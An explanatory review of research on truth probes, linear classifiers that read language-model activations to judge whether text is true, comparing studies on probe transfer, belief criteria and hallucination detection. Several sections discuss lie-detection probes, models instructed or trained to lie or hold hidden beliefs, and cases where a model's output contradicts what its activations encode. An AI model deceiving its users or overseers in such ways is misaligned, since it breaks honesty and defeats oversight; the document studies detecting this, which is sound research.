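# Why studies disagree about whether truthfulness is linearly decodable from model activations

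## What does it mean for truth to be linearly decodable?

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and predicts whether that text is true. Truth is "linearly decodable" if the simplest kind of classifier, a weighted sum compared with a threshold, can make this prediction accurately. Researchers build truth probes because models produce falsehoods, sometimes on questions they answer correctly when the wording is different, so a model's output is an unreliable guide to what it has computed. A working probe could detect these falsehoods from the activations. Since 2022, some research groups have found that linear probes are almost perfectly accurate, and others have found accuracy at or below chance, often on similar-looking sentences.

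### What a probe reads

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token, a layer computes an update from the current vector and the vectors at earlier tokens, then adds it to the current vector. This updated vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

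*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly studies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with 32 layers. Each layer produces a vector of 4,096 numbers at every token, so a sentence of eight tokens gives 256 vectors to choose from. Most researchers use the last token, because the vectors at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "The city of Paris is in France.", the vector at the full stop can depend on the whole sentence, while the vector at "The" cannot depend on "France".

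Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested by experiment where to read the activations. They asked a model whether the claim that Toronto is in Canada was TRUE or FALSE, and stored the activations. Then they ran the model on the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and copied the stored activations into this second run, one token and one layer at a time. Copying at the city's name moved the verdict towards TRUE, as expected, and so did copying at the end of the prompt. Copying at the last word and full stop of the statement also had this effect in a limited band of layers, so they looked for a representation of truth there. A shift of one token can matter, because at the last word the largest differences between activations sometimes tracked the word itself, and sentences ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or not.

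How well truth can be linearly decoded also depends on the layer. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that in the open model Pythia-6.9B, a linearly decodable truth signal builds up gradually over many layers.

### How to train one

The researcher collects statements with known truth values, runs each through the model and records one activation $h_i$ per statement, with a label $y_i$ of 1 for true and 0 for false. The model itself stays unchanged. The usual recipe for a linear probe is logistic regression. With $\mu$ for the mean of all the training activations, the probe's estimate that statement $i$ is true is

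$$p_i = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h_i - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training adjusts the weights $w$ to make the loss

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big]$$

as small as possible, which punishes confident mistakes hardest. The weight vector $w$ is the truth direction. The points with a score of exactly zero form a hyperplane (in two dimensions, a line), and the probe labels everything on one side of it true.

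Marks and Tegmark prefer a recipe that needs no optimisation at all. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}.$$

This invented example uses four activations, each with two numbers instead of thousands. Their overall mean is (2, 1.5). The activations for true statements average (3, 2) and those for false statements average (1, 1), so the difference of means is $w = (2, 1)$.

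| Statement | Label | Activation | Minus the mean | Score, $w = (2, 1)$ | Score, $w = (1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan | true | (3, 1) | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | 1 |
| Toronto is in Canada | true | (3, 3) | (1, 1.5) | 3.5 | 1 |
| Chicago is in Canada | false | (1, 0) | (−1, −1.5) | −3.5 | −1 |
| Hanoi is in Poland | false | (1, 2) | (−1, 0.5) | −1.5 | −1 |

The Tokyo sentence scores 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.5, which $\sigma$ turns into a probability of 0.82. The last column uses the direction that logistic regression approaches on the same four points. Because the points are separable, this direction is perpendicular to the hyperplane that separates them with the widest margin. Both probes classify all four points correctly. A fifth activation, (1.5, 4), becomes (−0.5, 2.5) after subtracting the mean. The difference-of-means probe scores it 1.5 and classifies it as true, while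 the logistic probe scores it −0.5 and classifies it as false. The four training examples don't determine which probe is right, and a good deal of the disagreement in this literature is of the same kind.

### Reading the score

Many papers grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

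Suppose the same probe, on another dataset, gives the true statements 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 and the false ones 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. It ranks only one of the nine true-false pairs correctly (0.6 against 0.4), so its AUROC is 1/9. This makes it a bad truth detector, but it still mostly separates true statements from false ones, and flipping the sign of its weights brings the AUROC back to 8/9. A probe with no information about truth would score near 0.5, so an AUROC near 0 is evidence of a strong signal with the wrong sign. Poulis and colleagues get AUROCs of almost exactly 0 when they train on affirmative sentences and test on negated ones at early layers.

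Accuracy depends on the threshold for labelling a sentence true, but AUROC does not, so the two can diverge on the same data. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), a classifier at layer 28 had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64% on sentences the LLM had written itself, because it labelled too many of them true. A higher threshold, chosen using a separate portion of the sentences, raised accuracy to 71%. When a paper reports only a drop in accuracy, the cause may therefore be just a poorly chosen threshold.

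### Three claims under one name

The weakest thing "linearly decodable" can mean is separability: some hyperplane splits the true from the false statements of one dataset. In high dimensions this is close to worthless as evidence. Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem, in the form that *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) gives it, counts the ways of labelling $N$ points in $M$ dimensions that a hyperplane through the origin can reproduce:

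$$C(N, M) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

The points must be in general position, which roughly means free of special alignments. If $N$ is no larger than $M$, the sum equals $2^N$, the number of all possible labellings. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) shows that with twice as many points as dimensions, a hyperplane can still produce half of the possible labellings. So with activations of 4,096 numbers, a hyperplane can perfectly split 4,096 statements by truth or by labels assigned by coin toss. Many truth datasets are smaller than that, including one of Marks and Tegmark's, which has 354 sentences.

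This holds for real activations. In *RAPTOR* (2026), a paper on probe training, a linear classifier reached zero training error in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset. The dataset of statements about cities was separable at 26 of 28 layers, and the sarcasm dataset was separable at all 28.

The standard defence against memorisation is to test the probe on statements it has not seen. Another is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy with real labels, a difference that *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), following Hewitt and Liang, calls selectivity. Azaria and Mitchell ran a similar check. Their classifier reached 62.5% accuracy on its own training data with shuffled labels and 86.4% with real ones, and they concluded that it lacked the capacity to memorise. That conclusion seems too strong, because they trained on roughly 5,000 sentences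 at a time with activations of 4,096 numbers, and at that ratio Cover's count makes practically every labelling linearly separable. They also stopped after five passes over the data, which probably held the classifier back at least as much as any lack of capacity. The gap between the two accuracies does show that the activations contain real structure, but not what that structure is.

Transfer is the stronger claim that a hyperplane trained on one kind of data also separates true statements from false ones in another. Held-out sentences from the same dataset cannot establish this, because they share the training set's template, topic and any other features that happen to correlate with truth there. In the larger models Marks and Tegmark tested, probes trained on comparisons between numbers classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. A memorised template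 cannot explain that result, so the probes must have relied on some property common to both datasets, which could be truth.

The strongest claim is that the model has a feature that represents truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, apply the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's conditions for representation to truth probes. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to the first two but drops the third. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the difference between carrying information and using it with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew can forecast well just by reversing every tip, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts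 or invest by them. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate information about truth from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information.

Testing whether a model uses a direction requires an intervention. Marks and Tegmark added their truth directions to the activations of false translation statements and measured how far the model's output moved toward "true", on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is the full confidence it shows for true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, with directions trained on statements about cities and their negations, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.85 and the logistic regression direction 0.33, although the two classified the translations about equally well. A direction that decodes truth well is therefore not necessarily one the model uses. A large effect also doesn't guarantee that a direction represents truth, since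 one they derived from nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings scored 0.70.

### The first papers

Linear probes came out of work on image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared them to thermometers placed throughout a network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer probed. No layer can add information about the picture, so the error must have fallen because later layers arrange the same information in a way that a linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio also warned that a probe with too many inputs might fit random labels, which would make its results meaningless.

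Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, brought the idea to truth, and without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a yes–no question and writes it out twice, once with each answer. It then looks for a direction that gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ with a small value of

$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

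The first term penalizes probabilities that don't sum to one, and the second penalizes the trivial solution of one half for both. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. CCS also transferred between quite different tasks, which Burns and colleagues took as a sign that models may have a task-independent representation of truth. They added that a model must be able to evaluate the truth of its input and must actually be doing so, a condition that later work has sometimes overlooked.

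In April 2023 Azaria and Mitchell returned to using labeled data and trained a nonlinear classifier, a network with three hidden layers. They trained it on statements about five topics, such as animals and chemical elements, and tested it on a sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7b. Because the classifier is nonlinear, this result cannot establish that truth is linearly decodable, although it is often cited as evidence for truth directions.

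Two months later, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) probed attention heads, the components within a layer that bring in information from other tokens, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes on many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. Li and colleagues then steered the model by adding the truthful directions to the activations of selected heads while it wrote its answers. The share of truthful answers from Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

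The first objections followed within weeks, when Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt two of these methods on a larger LLaMA model. Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers generalized to new topics but mostly scored below chance on negated sentences. CCS scored between 50% and 57%. The lowest possible score was 50%, because CCS does not determine which side of its split is "true" and the evaluation uses whichever labeling scores higher. CCS had usually learned only to separate sentences with a negation from those without one.

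They also object, independently of any one experiment, that a probe learns whatever feature matches its labels. On a clean dataset, "true and commonly believed" or "true and in the style of Wikipedia" matches the labels as well as "true" does. Requiring consistency doesn't rule out these alternatives, because the probabilities that a sentence is and isn't "true and commonly believed" also sum to one. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes a related criticism of CCS, arguing that once the method has removed the obvious difference between "yes" and "no", the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge.

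Later in 2023, Marks and Tegmark responded with simpler statements, including negations, and with the transfer tests and interventions described above. They concluded that large enough models linearly represent the truth of factual statements, but acknowledged that tests on such uncontroversial statements could not distinguish truth from what is "commonly believed".

Researchers agree that a linear probe can separate true from false sentences within one tidy dataset. They disagree about whether the direction it finds stays the same when the topic, wording, layer or situation changes. If the direction changes, they still have to determine whether the model lacks a common truth direction or the probe merely learned something other than truth.

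## Are the studies measuring the same kind of truth?

The studies often measure different kinds of truth. A probe learns to predict whatever its labels mark, and papers that use the word "truthfulness" label at least four different properties. Two probes can therefore classify the same text in opposite ways and each be correct about the property it was trained to detect.

### Four things a label can mark

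Statement truth is whether a sentence the model reads is true. Marks and Tegmark study this, as do Poulis and colleagues. Poulis and colleagues count a statement as true if its gold label, the answer the dataset's makers consider correct, is "true". They apply this rule to everything from city locations to sums such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48".

Answer correctness is whether the model's own answer is right. Poulis and colleagues call this "output truth", distinguish it from the "input truth" they study, and list five papers from 2025 that probe for output truth. Researchers call a wrong answer a hallucination, though models give wrong answers for more than one reason.

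Output is truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it matches the model's beliefs, a distinction that the blog post *Iterative refinement stages of lying in LLMs* credits to Evans and colleagues. Researchers can't observe those beliefs directly, so they need a proxy. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses Liars' Bench, a dataset that counts a reply as a lie if the model gets a statement wrong when instructed to deceive but gets it right otherwise. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, sets a stricter standard, using 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief that they reveal in their written reasoning and carry over to new tasks. Most earlier models of this kind do not meet that standard, according to the accompanying post of the same name.

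Intent to deceive is different again. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver believes to be false. For systems that may not have intentions, Berger instead defines deception as behaviour that causes false beliefs and occurs because those beliefs serve the system's goals.

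Suppose a model has learned, correctly, that Paris is the capital of France and, incorrectly, that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A researcher shows it a true sentence, asks whether the sentence is true, and varies the instruction.

| Sentence the model reads | Instruction | Reply | Statement truth | Answer correctness | Honesty | Intent to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Be sincere | Yes | true | correct | honest | no |
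| Paris is the capital of France | Lie | No, it is Lyon | true | wrong | dishonest | yes |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | Be sincere | No, it is Sydney | true | wrong | honest | no |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | Lie | Yes, it is Canberra | true | correct | dishonest | yes |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | Mislead without lying | Parliament sits there | true | correct, if graded as a yes | honest | yes |

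The model reads a true sentence in every row, so statement truth never changes. In the Paris rows, the correct answer is also the honest one, so a researcher could swap the correctness and honesty labels without noticing. For Canberra, the sincere answer is wrong and the lie is correct. A perfect honesty probe scored against correctness labels would therefore get an AUROC of 1 on the two Paris rows and 0 on the Canberra rows with direct answers.

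Real datasets mix statements the model is right about with statements it is wrong about. If a model is wrong about 10% of the statements in a dataset, a probe that detects its beliefs perfectly scores 90% against the gold labels, and a probe that scores 95% must be using something besides belief. The Liars' Bench rule avoids this problem by not counting a correct reply, such as "Yes, it is Canberra", as a lie, even when the model believes it is false.

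Berger studies misleading truths like the one in the last row. Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie, and an answer that misleads without being false. For a question about the hippopotamus's diet, the misleading answer is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. A probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for about 3,700 true and false statements flagged 84% of the lies but only 54% of the misleading answers, along with 23% of the honest ones. When Berger trained and tested the probe on the same kind of statements, but placed each one after a question in a dialogue, it flagged 74% of the misleading answers and 7% of the honest ones.

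That improvement is hard to interpret as detection of intent. The training labels still marked only truth and falsity, and Berger gave the model ready-made answers without instructing it to deceive, so it had no deceptive plan to detect. Some of the misleading answers also fail to address the question, and a probe that sees the question could be detecting that mismatch instead.

### What a state must do to count as a belief

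To label a model's statement honest or dishonest, researchers must assume that the model has beliefs and that someone can find out what they are. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that gold labels can show what a model believes. To train a probe, researchers need sentences whose truth the model could know and people can label beyond dispute. This excludes "France is hexagonal" and any claim about how a $15 minimum wage affects unemployment, although a probe would be most useful on disputed or unsettled claims. On the remaining sentences, the labels match common belief as well as they match truth, and labeling errors make this problem worse. Azaria and Mitchell's data include the sentence that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true. With enough labels like that, a probe for common belief would score higher than a probe for truth.

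They add that a probe's probabilities are not the model's degrees of belief, because training penalises only the probe, not the model, for bad probabilities. In the CCS method, for example, a probe that gives a statement 0.6 and its negation 0.4 has a loss of 0.16. Changing these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01 cuts the loss to 0.0001, however unsure the model is.

The same two philosophers later proposed a positive standard. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false and that the model uses, with other information, to work out its output. They set four requirements, each a matter of degree:

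- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it gives opposite verdicts on a sentence and its negation, the same verdict on a paraphrase, and also works for combinations such as "A and B".
- **Uniformity:** one way of decoding it works across subjects, from cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** changing the state changes the output in the way a change of belief would. If an experimenter flips the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry", the model should stop recommending an umbrella to someone going out in the rain.

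Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the uniformity criterion is mainly for the researcher's convenience. A model could track truth in a different way for each subject and still, in some sense, have beliefs. The use criterion is the hardest to test because a deceptive model also does better with accurate beliefs, so more truthful output is not the only possible sign that a belief has improved.

One reply is to use simple, uncontroversial statements, as Marks and Tegmark did. The gold label and the model's belief are then likely to match, but the experiment is limited to cases like Paris, where it can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for belief. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) similarly concludes from the criticisms of CCS that a probe may find truth as judged from some perspective other than the model's own.

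A more sceptical reply is that there are no beliefs to find, since a language model only predicts the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann answer that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit and still need beliefs about companies, and keeping track of what is true could likewise help a model predict text. They conclude only that whether models have beliefs is an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the argument from training, and the claim that memorisation and shallow shortcuts explain everything models do. *Are language models rational?* (2024) instead points out that imagining something also involves representing it, but only belief is correct or incorrect according to whether its content is true. A probe that detects whether a statement is true in the story the model is writing has therefore found a representation, but not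 necessarily a belief.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a less demanding view of belief, dispositionalism, on which believing something is being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. On that view, a model could have beliefs with no single internal state for a probe to find, so a probe's failure would be little evidence against them. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that many accounts of belief need no internal representation. They still look for one because a model cannot collect on a bet and does little except produce text, while researchers can inspect every number in it. Their point about limited behaviour is weaker for the language agents that *AI Wellbeing* discusses, which take actions as well as answer questions.

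Researchers may also be able to partly avoid relying on gold labels. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest describing an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, then probing the model on "The ball drawn is purple". The right label is 0.4 regardless of what the model learned in training, although the researcher still has to assume that the model can work out the odds.

### When the probe and the output disagree

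If a probe did read beliefs, a confident disagreement between the probe and the model's output would look like a lie. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined such disagreements in two early open models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. It used two methods to get answers from each model. A "query" compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. A linear probe estimates whether an answer is correct from the last layer's activation on the question with that answer attached. The questions came from three datasets: BoolQ (yes–no questions), SciQ (science exams) and CREAK (true and false claims).

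Liu and colleagues sort the disagreements between a model's output and a probe into three kinds. In "confabulation", the output is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. In "deception", a term they use without making any claim about intentions, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. In "heterogeneity", the output and the probe each do better on different questions.

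The probes were more accurate overall. On SciQ, GPT-J's queries were right 84.1% of the time and its probe 88.6%. But queries and probes rarely contradicted each other confidently on SciQ and BoolQ, and on both datasets the query was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. A weighted average of the two reached 90.5% on SciQ, which would be impossible if the probe already captured all the information in the output. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, meaning that its confidence matched how often it was right.

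Only CREAK had many "deception" cases, and there are reasons to discount them. The models answered CREAK questions correctly 51.1% and 50.4% of the time, barely better than chance, and Liu and colleagues used a single prompt template and suspect that better ones exist. A badly posed question can lead a model to give a confident wrong answer even when it doesn't know the right one. The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples, while the model answered without any. After fine-tuning on the same kind of data, GPT2-XL's answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. A disagreement between probe and output is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty by itself.

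### True, false and neither

All the probes so far must classify every statement as true or false, but a model may treat a statement as neither. The gold label of "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau does not treat the statement as false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) therefore defines three cases. A statement $\phi$ is true for a model with knowledge $K$ if $P(\phi \mid K)$ reaches a threshold, false if $P(\neg\phi \mid K)$ reaches a threshold, and neither if both probabilities fall short. A two-class probe assumes that the two probabilities sum to 1, which rules out the third case.

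To test this, they wrote statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and added "neither" statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Their probe combines three linear classifiers, for true, false and neither, into one verdict, and reads every token instead of only the last. They compared it with two-class probes on 16 open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, letting the two-class probes abstain and counting that as "neither". The two-class probes still often confidently classified statements about invented things as true or false. The three-class probe did better, including on topics it had not been trained on.

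Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that truth and falsehood are not opposites inside these models, because the directions they found for "true" and "false" were not exactly opposite. This does not quite follow, since the directions can differ in this way even when truth varies along a single axis. In a simple example, each activation has two numbers, one for truth and one for familiarity, with true statements at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and invented ones at (0, −1). The widest-margin classifier for "true against everything else" has direction (2, 1), and the one for "false against everything else" has direction (−2, 1). Their cosine similarity is −0.6, where −1 would mean opposite and 0 perpendicular. The evidence for a third signal is stronger than the evidence against a common axis, and that signal could simply be whether the model recognises the names.

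In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) measured how much the treatment of "neither" items matters. They used the same three topics and also tested 16 models. First they trained a probe to separate true statements from false statements, invented ones, fictional ones ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and random noise shaped like activations. Then they relabelled one of the last three groups as true, retrained the probe on the same activations, and counted how many of its classifications flipped.

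| Topic | Invented relabelled as true | Fictional relabelled as true | Noise relabelled as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 4.8% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Medical indications | 12.2% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Word definitions | 40.6% | 8.2% | 7.3% |

Relabelling fictional statements had about as little effect as relabelling noise, or less. Relabelling invented statements had the largest effect, especially for word definitions, where 33% of all verdicts changed from true to not true and the new truth direction was often almost perpendicular to the old one. Dies and colleagues attribute this to familiarity. Activations for fictional statements lie far from those for true ones, so a probe can reclassify them without changing much else, while activations for invented statements lie close to those for both true and false ones.

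They describe the flips as a weakness in how the models represent truth. But the activations never changed, so the flips equally show how much a truth direction depends on a labelling decision. Nobody would deliberately label "Dostab is a scencer" as true, but a dataset of real facts can have much the same effect whenever it includes a true statement about something the model has never encountered.

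## Do wrong answers look different from right ones inside the model?

Some wrong answers look quite different from right ones inside the model, but others are hard to tell apart. Studies that probe for answer correctness report very different scores, largely because they collect different kinds of wrong answers.

Aiersilan (2026) reports some of the highest scores in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*. Aiersilan ran right and wrong answers from four datasets through three open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and weights rounded to four bits. A linear probe on a single layer, usually in the middle of the network or a little later, separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs from 0.904 to 1.000.

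| Dataset | Source of the wrong answers | AUROC across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 0.904–0.915 |
| FEVER | claims that Wikipedia refutes | 0.921–0.960 |
| HaluEval | text written by another language model | 0.997–0.998 |
| Synthetic facts | one word swapped, such as Berlin for Paris | 0.998–1.000 |

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) come close to the opposite conclusion. They argue that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has stored about the subject of the question, so a wrong answer that comes from such recall produces activations much like those of a right one. This challenges earlier work that treats activations as a signal of correctness, including studies by Azaria and Mitchell and by Orgad and colleagues.

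### Sorting errors by how the model made them

Cheang and colleagues took facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, using only four relations that each have one checkable answer: father, mother, spouse and date of birth. They turned each fact into an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the father of [person] is", and had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete it. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the database, and used another language model to judge the cases that simple matching could not settle.

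They then ran the prompt again for each wrong answer, this time blocking attention from the person's name. Attention carries information between tokens, so the model now had to continue the sentence largely without knowing whom it was about. If $P$ is the model's original probability distribution over the next token and $Q$ the distribution after blocking, the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart they are:

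$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}+\tfrac12\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

With this logarithm, it is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no tokens. With two possible tokens, a change from 90–10 to 10–90 gives 0.53, and one from 60–40 to 40–60 gives 0.03.

The threshold is the average divergence for the model's correct answers. Cheang and colleagues call a wrong answer above the threshold an associated hallucination, and any other wrong answer an unassociated one. They illustrate the first kind with the answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears alongside his name in training text. An example of the second kind is the answer that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland. The model has learned nothing about her, so her name hardly affects the guess.

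LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues trained separate detectors for each kind of hallucination. They trained each detector on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested it on 200 of each.

| What the detector uses | AUROC, associated | AUROC, unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
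| Activations at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention paid to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views predict unassociated hallucinations nearly as well as the probes do, even though they contain no information about the model's answer. A probe could therefore do well on these errors just by detecting that the person is obscure. At layer 25, the activations for unassociated hallucinations resemble one another (average cosine similarity about 0.5), probably because little besides the shared template has shaped them. The activations for correct answers and for associated hallucinations are each much more varied, with an average similarity of about 0.2.

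Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B to decline questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, while keeping its correct answers. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations. It declined 28% of those that had led to associated hallucinations, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of those it had answered correctly.

### Does the sorting produce the result?

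The sorting already depends on attention to the name, so blocking this attention unsurprisingly disrupts associated hallucinations much more than unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that they also corrupted the activations at the name and at the last token, which they had not used for sorting. Both interventions strongly affected correct answers and associated hallucinations, and affected unassociated hallucinations less.

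That reply is incomplete. Later tokens can get information from the name only through attention, so errors chosen for their dependence on that attention will almost inevitably also be affected when the name's activations are corrupted. The threshold is also an average over correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it, and the "unassociated" group probably mixes blind guesses with errors that depended moderately on the name.

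The sorting is still useful as a control. It picks out errors that depend on the name at least as much as a typical correct answer does, so a probe can no longer succeed just by detecting that the model is guessing. The AUROC is then 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), which is weak but clearly above chance. This signal may not reflect truth, though. For example, if the model is right about birth dates more often than about fathers, a probe could improve its score by recognising the template.

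The last-token probe used the final layer, which may also have lowered its score. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.92 at layer 16 but only 0.87 near the output. A drop of that size would not explain the gap between 0.69 and 0.93.

Better support comes from an experiment that does not sort errors by attention. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small language models on some of their profiles. They used a setting $\rho$ to control how often a surname determined an attribute, and otherwise drew the attribute at random. As $\rho$ rose, linear probes and the other detectors they tried became worse at finding the models' false answers.

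They saw the same trend in two much larger open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. In this test, they estimated association from how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Most detectors did barely better than chance where this overlap was greatest.

Some of this failure is unavoidable in the surname experiment. If a person doesn't appear in a model's training data and the model answers from the surname alone, it has no information about whether that person fits the surname's pattern, so no probe on its activations could separate its correct guesses from its wrong ones. The Obama example is different because a model that says Chicago may well have stored Honolulu too. Its activations could then contain evidence of the error, and a better probe might find it.

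### How a pooled score hides the hard cases

Most studies report one AUROC for all errors together. For a single detector, this score is the average of its AUROCs on each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is. Of LLaMA-3-8B's 8,787 errors, 84% are unassociated, so the two last-token scores would combine to

$$0.84 \times 0.93 + 0.16 \times 0.69 \approx 0.89.$$

A reader who saw only the 0.89 would not know that the detector was weak on one error in six. The calculation is only illustrative because it combines scores from separately trained probes. When Cheang and colleagues trained on both kinds of hallucination at once, performance on the unassociated kind fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8, so a real pooled score would be lower.

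The mix of errors also depends on how well known the people in the questions are. For the least-viewed people on Wikipedia, 94% of answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. For the most-viewed, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated. With the same two AUROCs, the pooled score would be 0.93 for the obscure group and 0.86 for the famous one. Two studies could report scores this far apart just because one asked about better-known people.

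### Supplied answers and the model's own mistakes

The errors that Aiersilan's probes detected came from the datasets, which supplied every answer, right or wrong, rather than from the models. Aiersilan points out that this gave the probes an advantage over methods that sample several answers to a question and measure how much those answers disagree. These methods had no access to the supplied answer, so they had no basis for scoring a question differently when it was paired with a right answer than with a wrong one. None of them scored above 0.541.

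Cho and colleagues made the most direct comparison between supplied answers and a model's own. In their main results, on TruthfulQA and again with supplied answers, probes on 11 models reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97, close to Aiersilan's results. They then compared the two kinds of answer on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, using the model Qwen2-7B. Their detector compares an activation's distance from the average right answer with its distance from the average wrong one. It scored 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on answers the model had chosen itself. The second figure is imprecise because it is based on only 199 answers, but the drop of 27 points is too large to be explained by that imprecision.

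One possible explanation is that a probe tested on supplied answers can do well by detecting which answer the model favours. Suppose a model gets 80% of five-option questions right, and a probe gives 1 to the option the model would choose and 0 to every other option. A researcher supplies the right answer and one random wrong answer for each question. The right answer scores 1 in 80% of cases and the wrong one in 5%, so the AUROC is 0.875. If the researcher instead tests the probe on the answers the model chooses, every answer scores 1 whether it is right or wrong, so the AUROC is 0.5.

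On TruthfulQA, Qwen2-7B's own verdicts on whether the answers were true had an AUROC of 0.48, while Cho and colleagues' detector reached 0.93. The detector must therefore have used something besides the preference the model expressed.

Supplied answers don't guarantee a high score either. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used school science questions with one right and three wrong options. They computed a difference-of-means direction from 50 questions. In the small model Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this direction separated 500 right options from 1,499 wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability the model gave to each answer.

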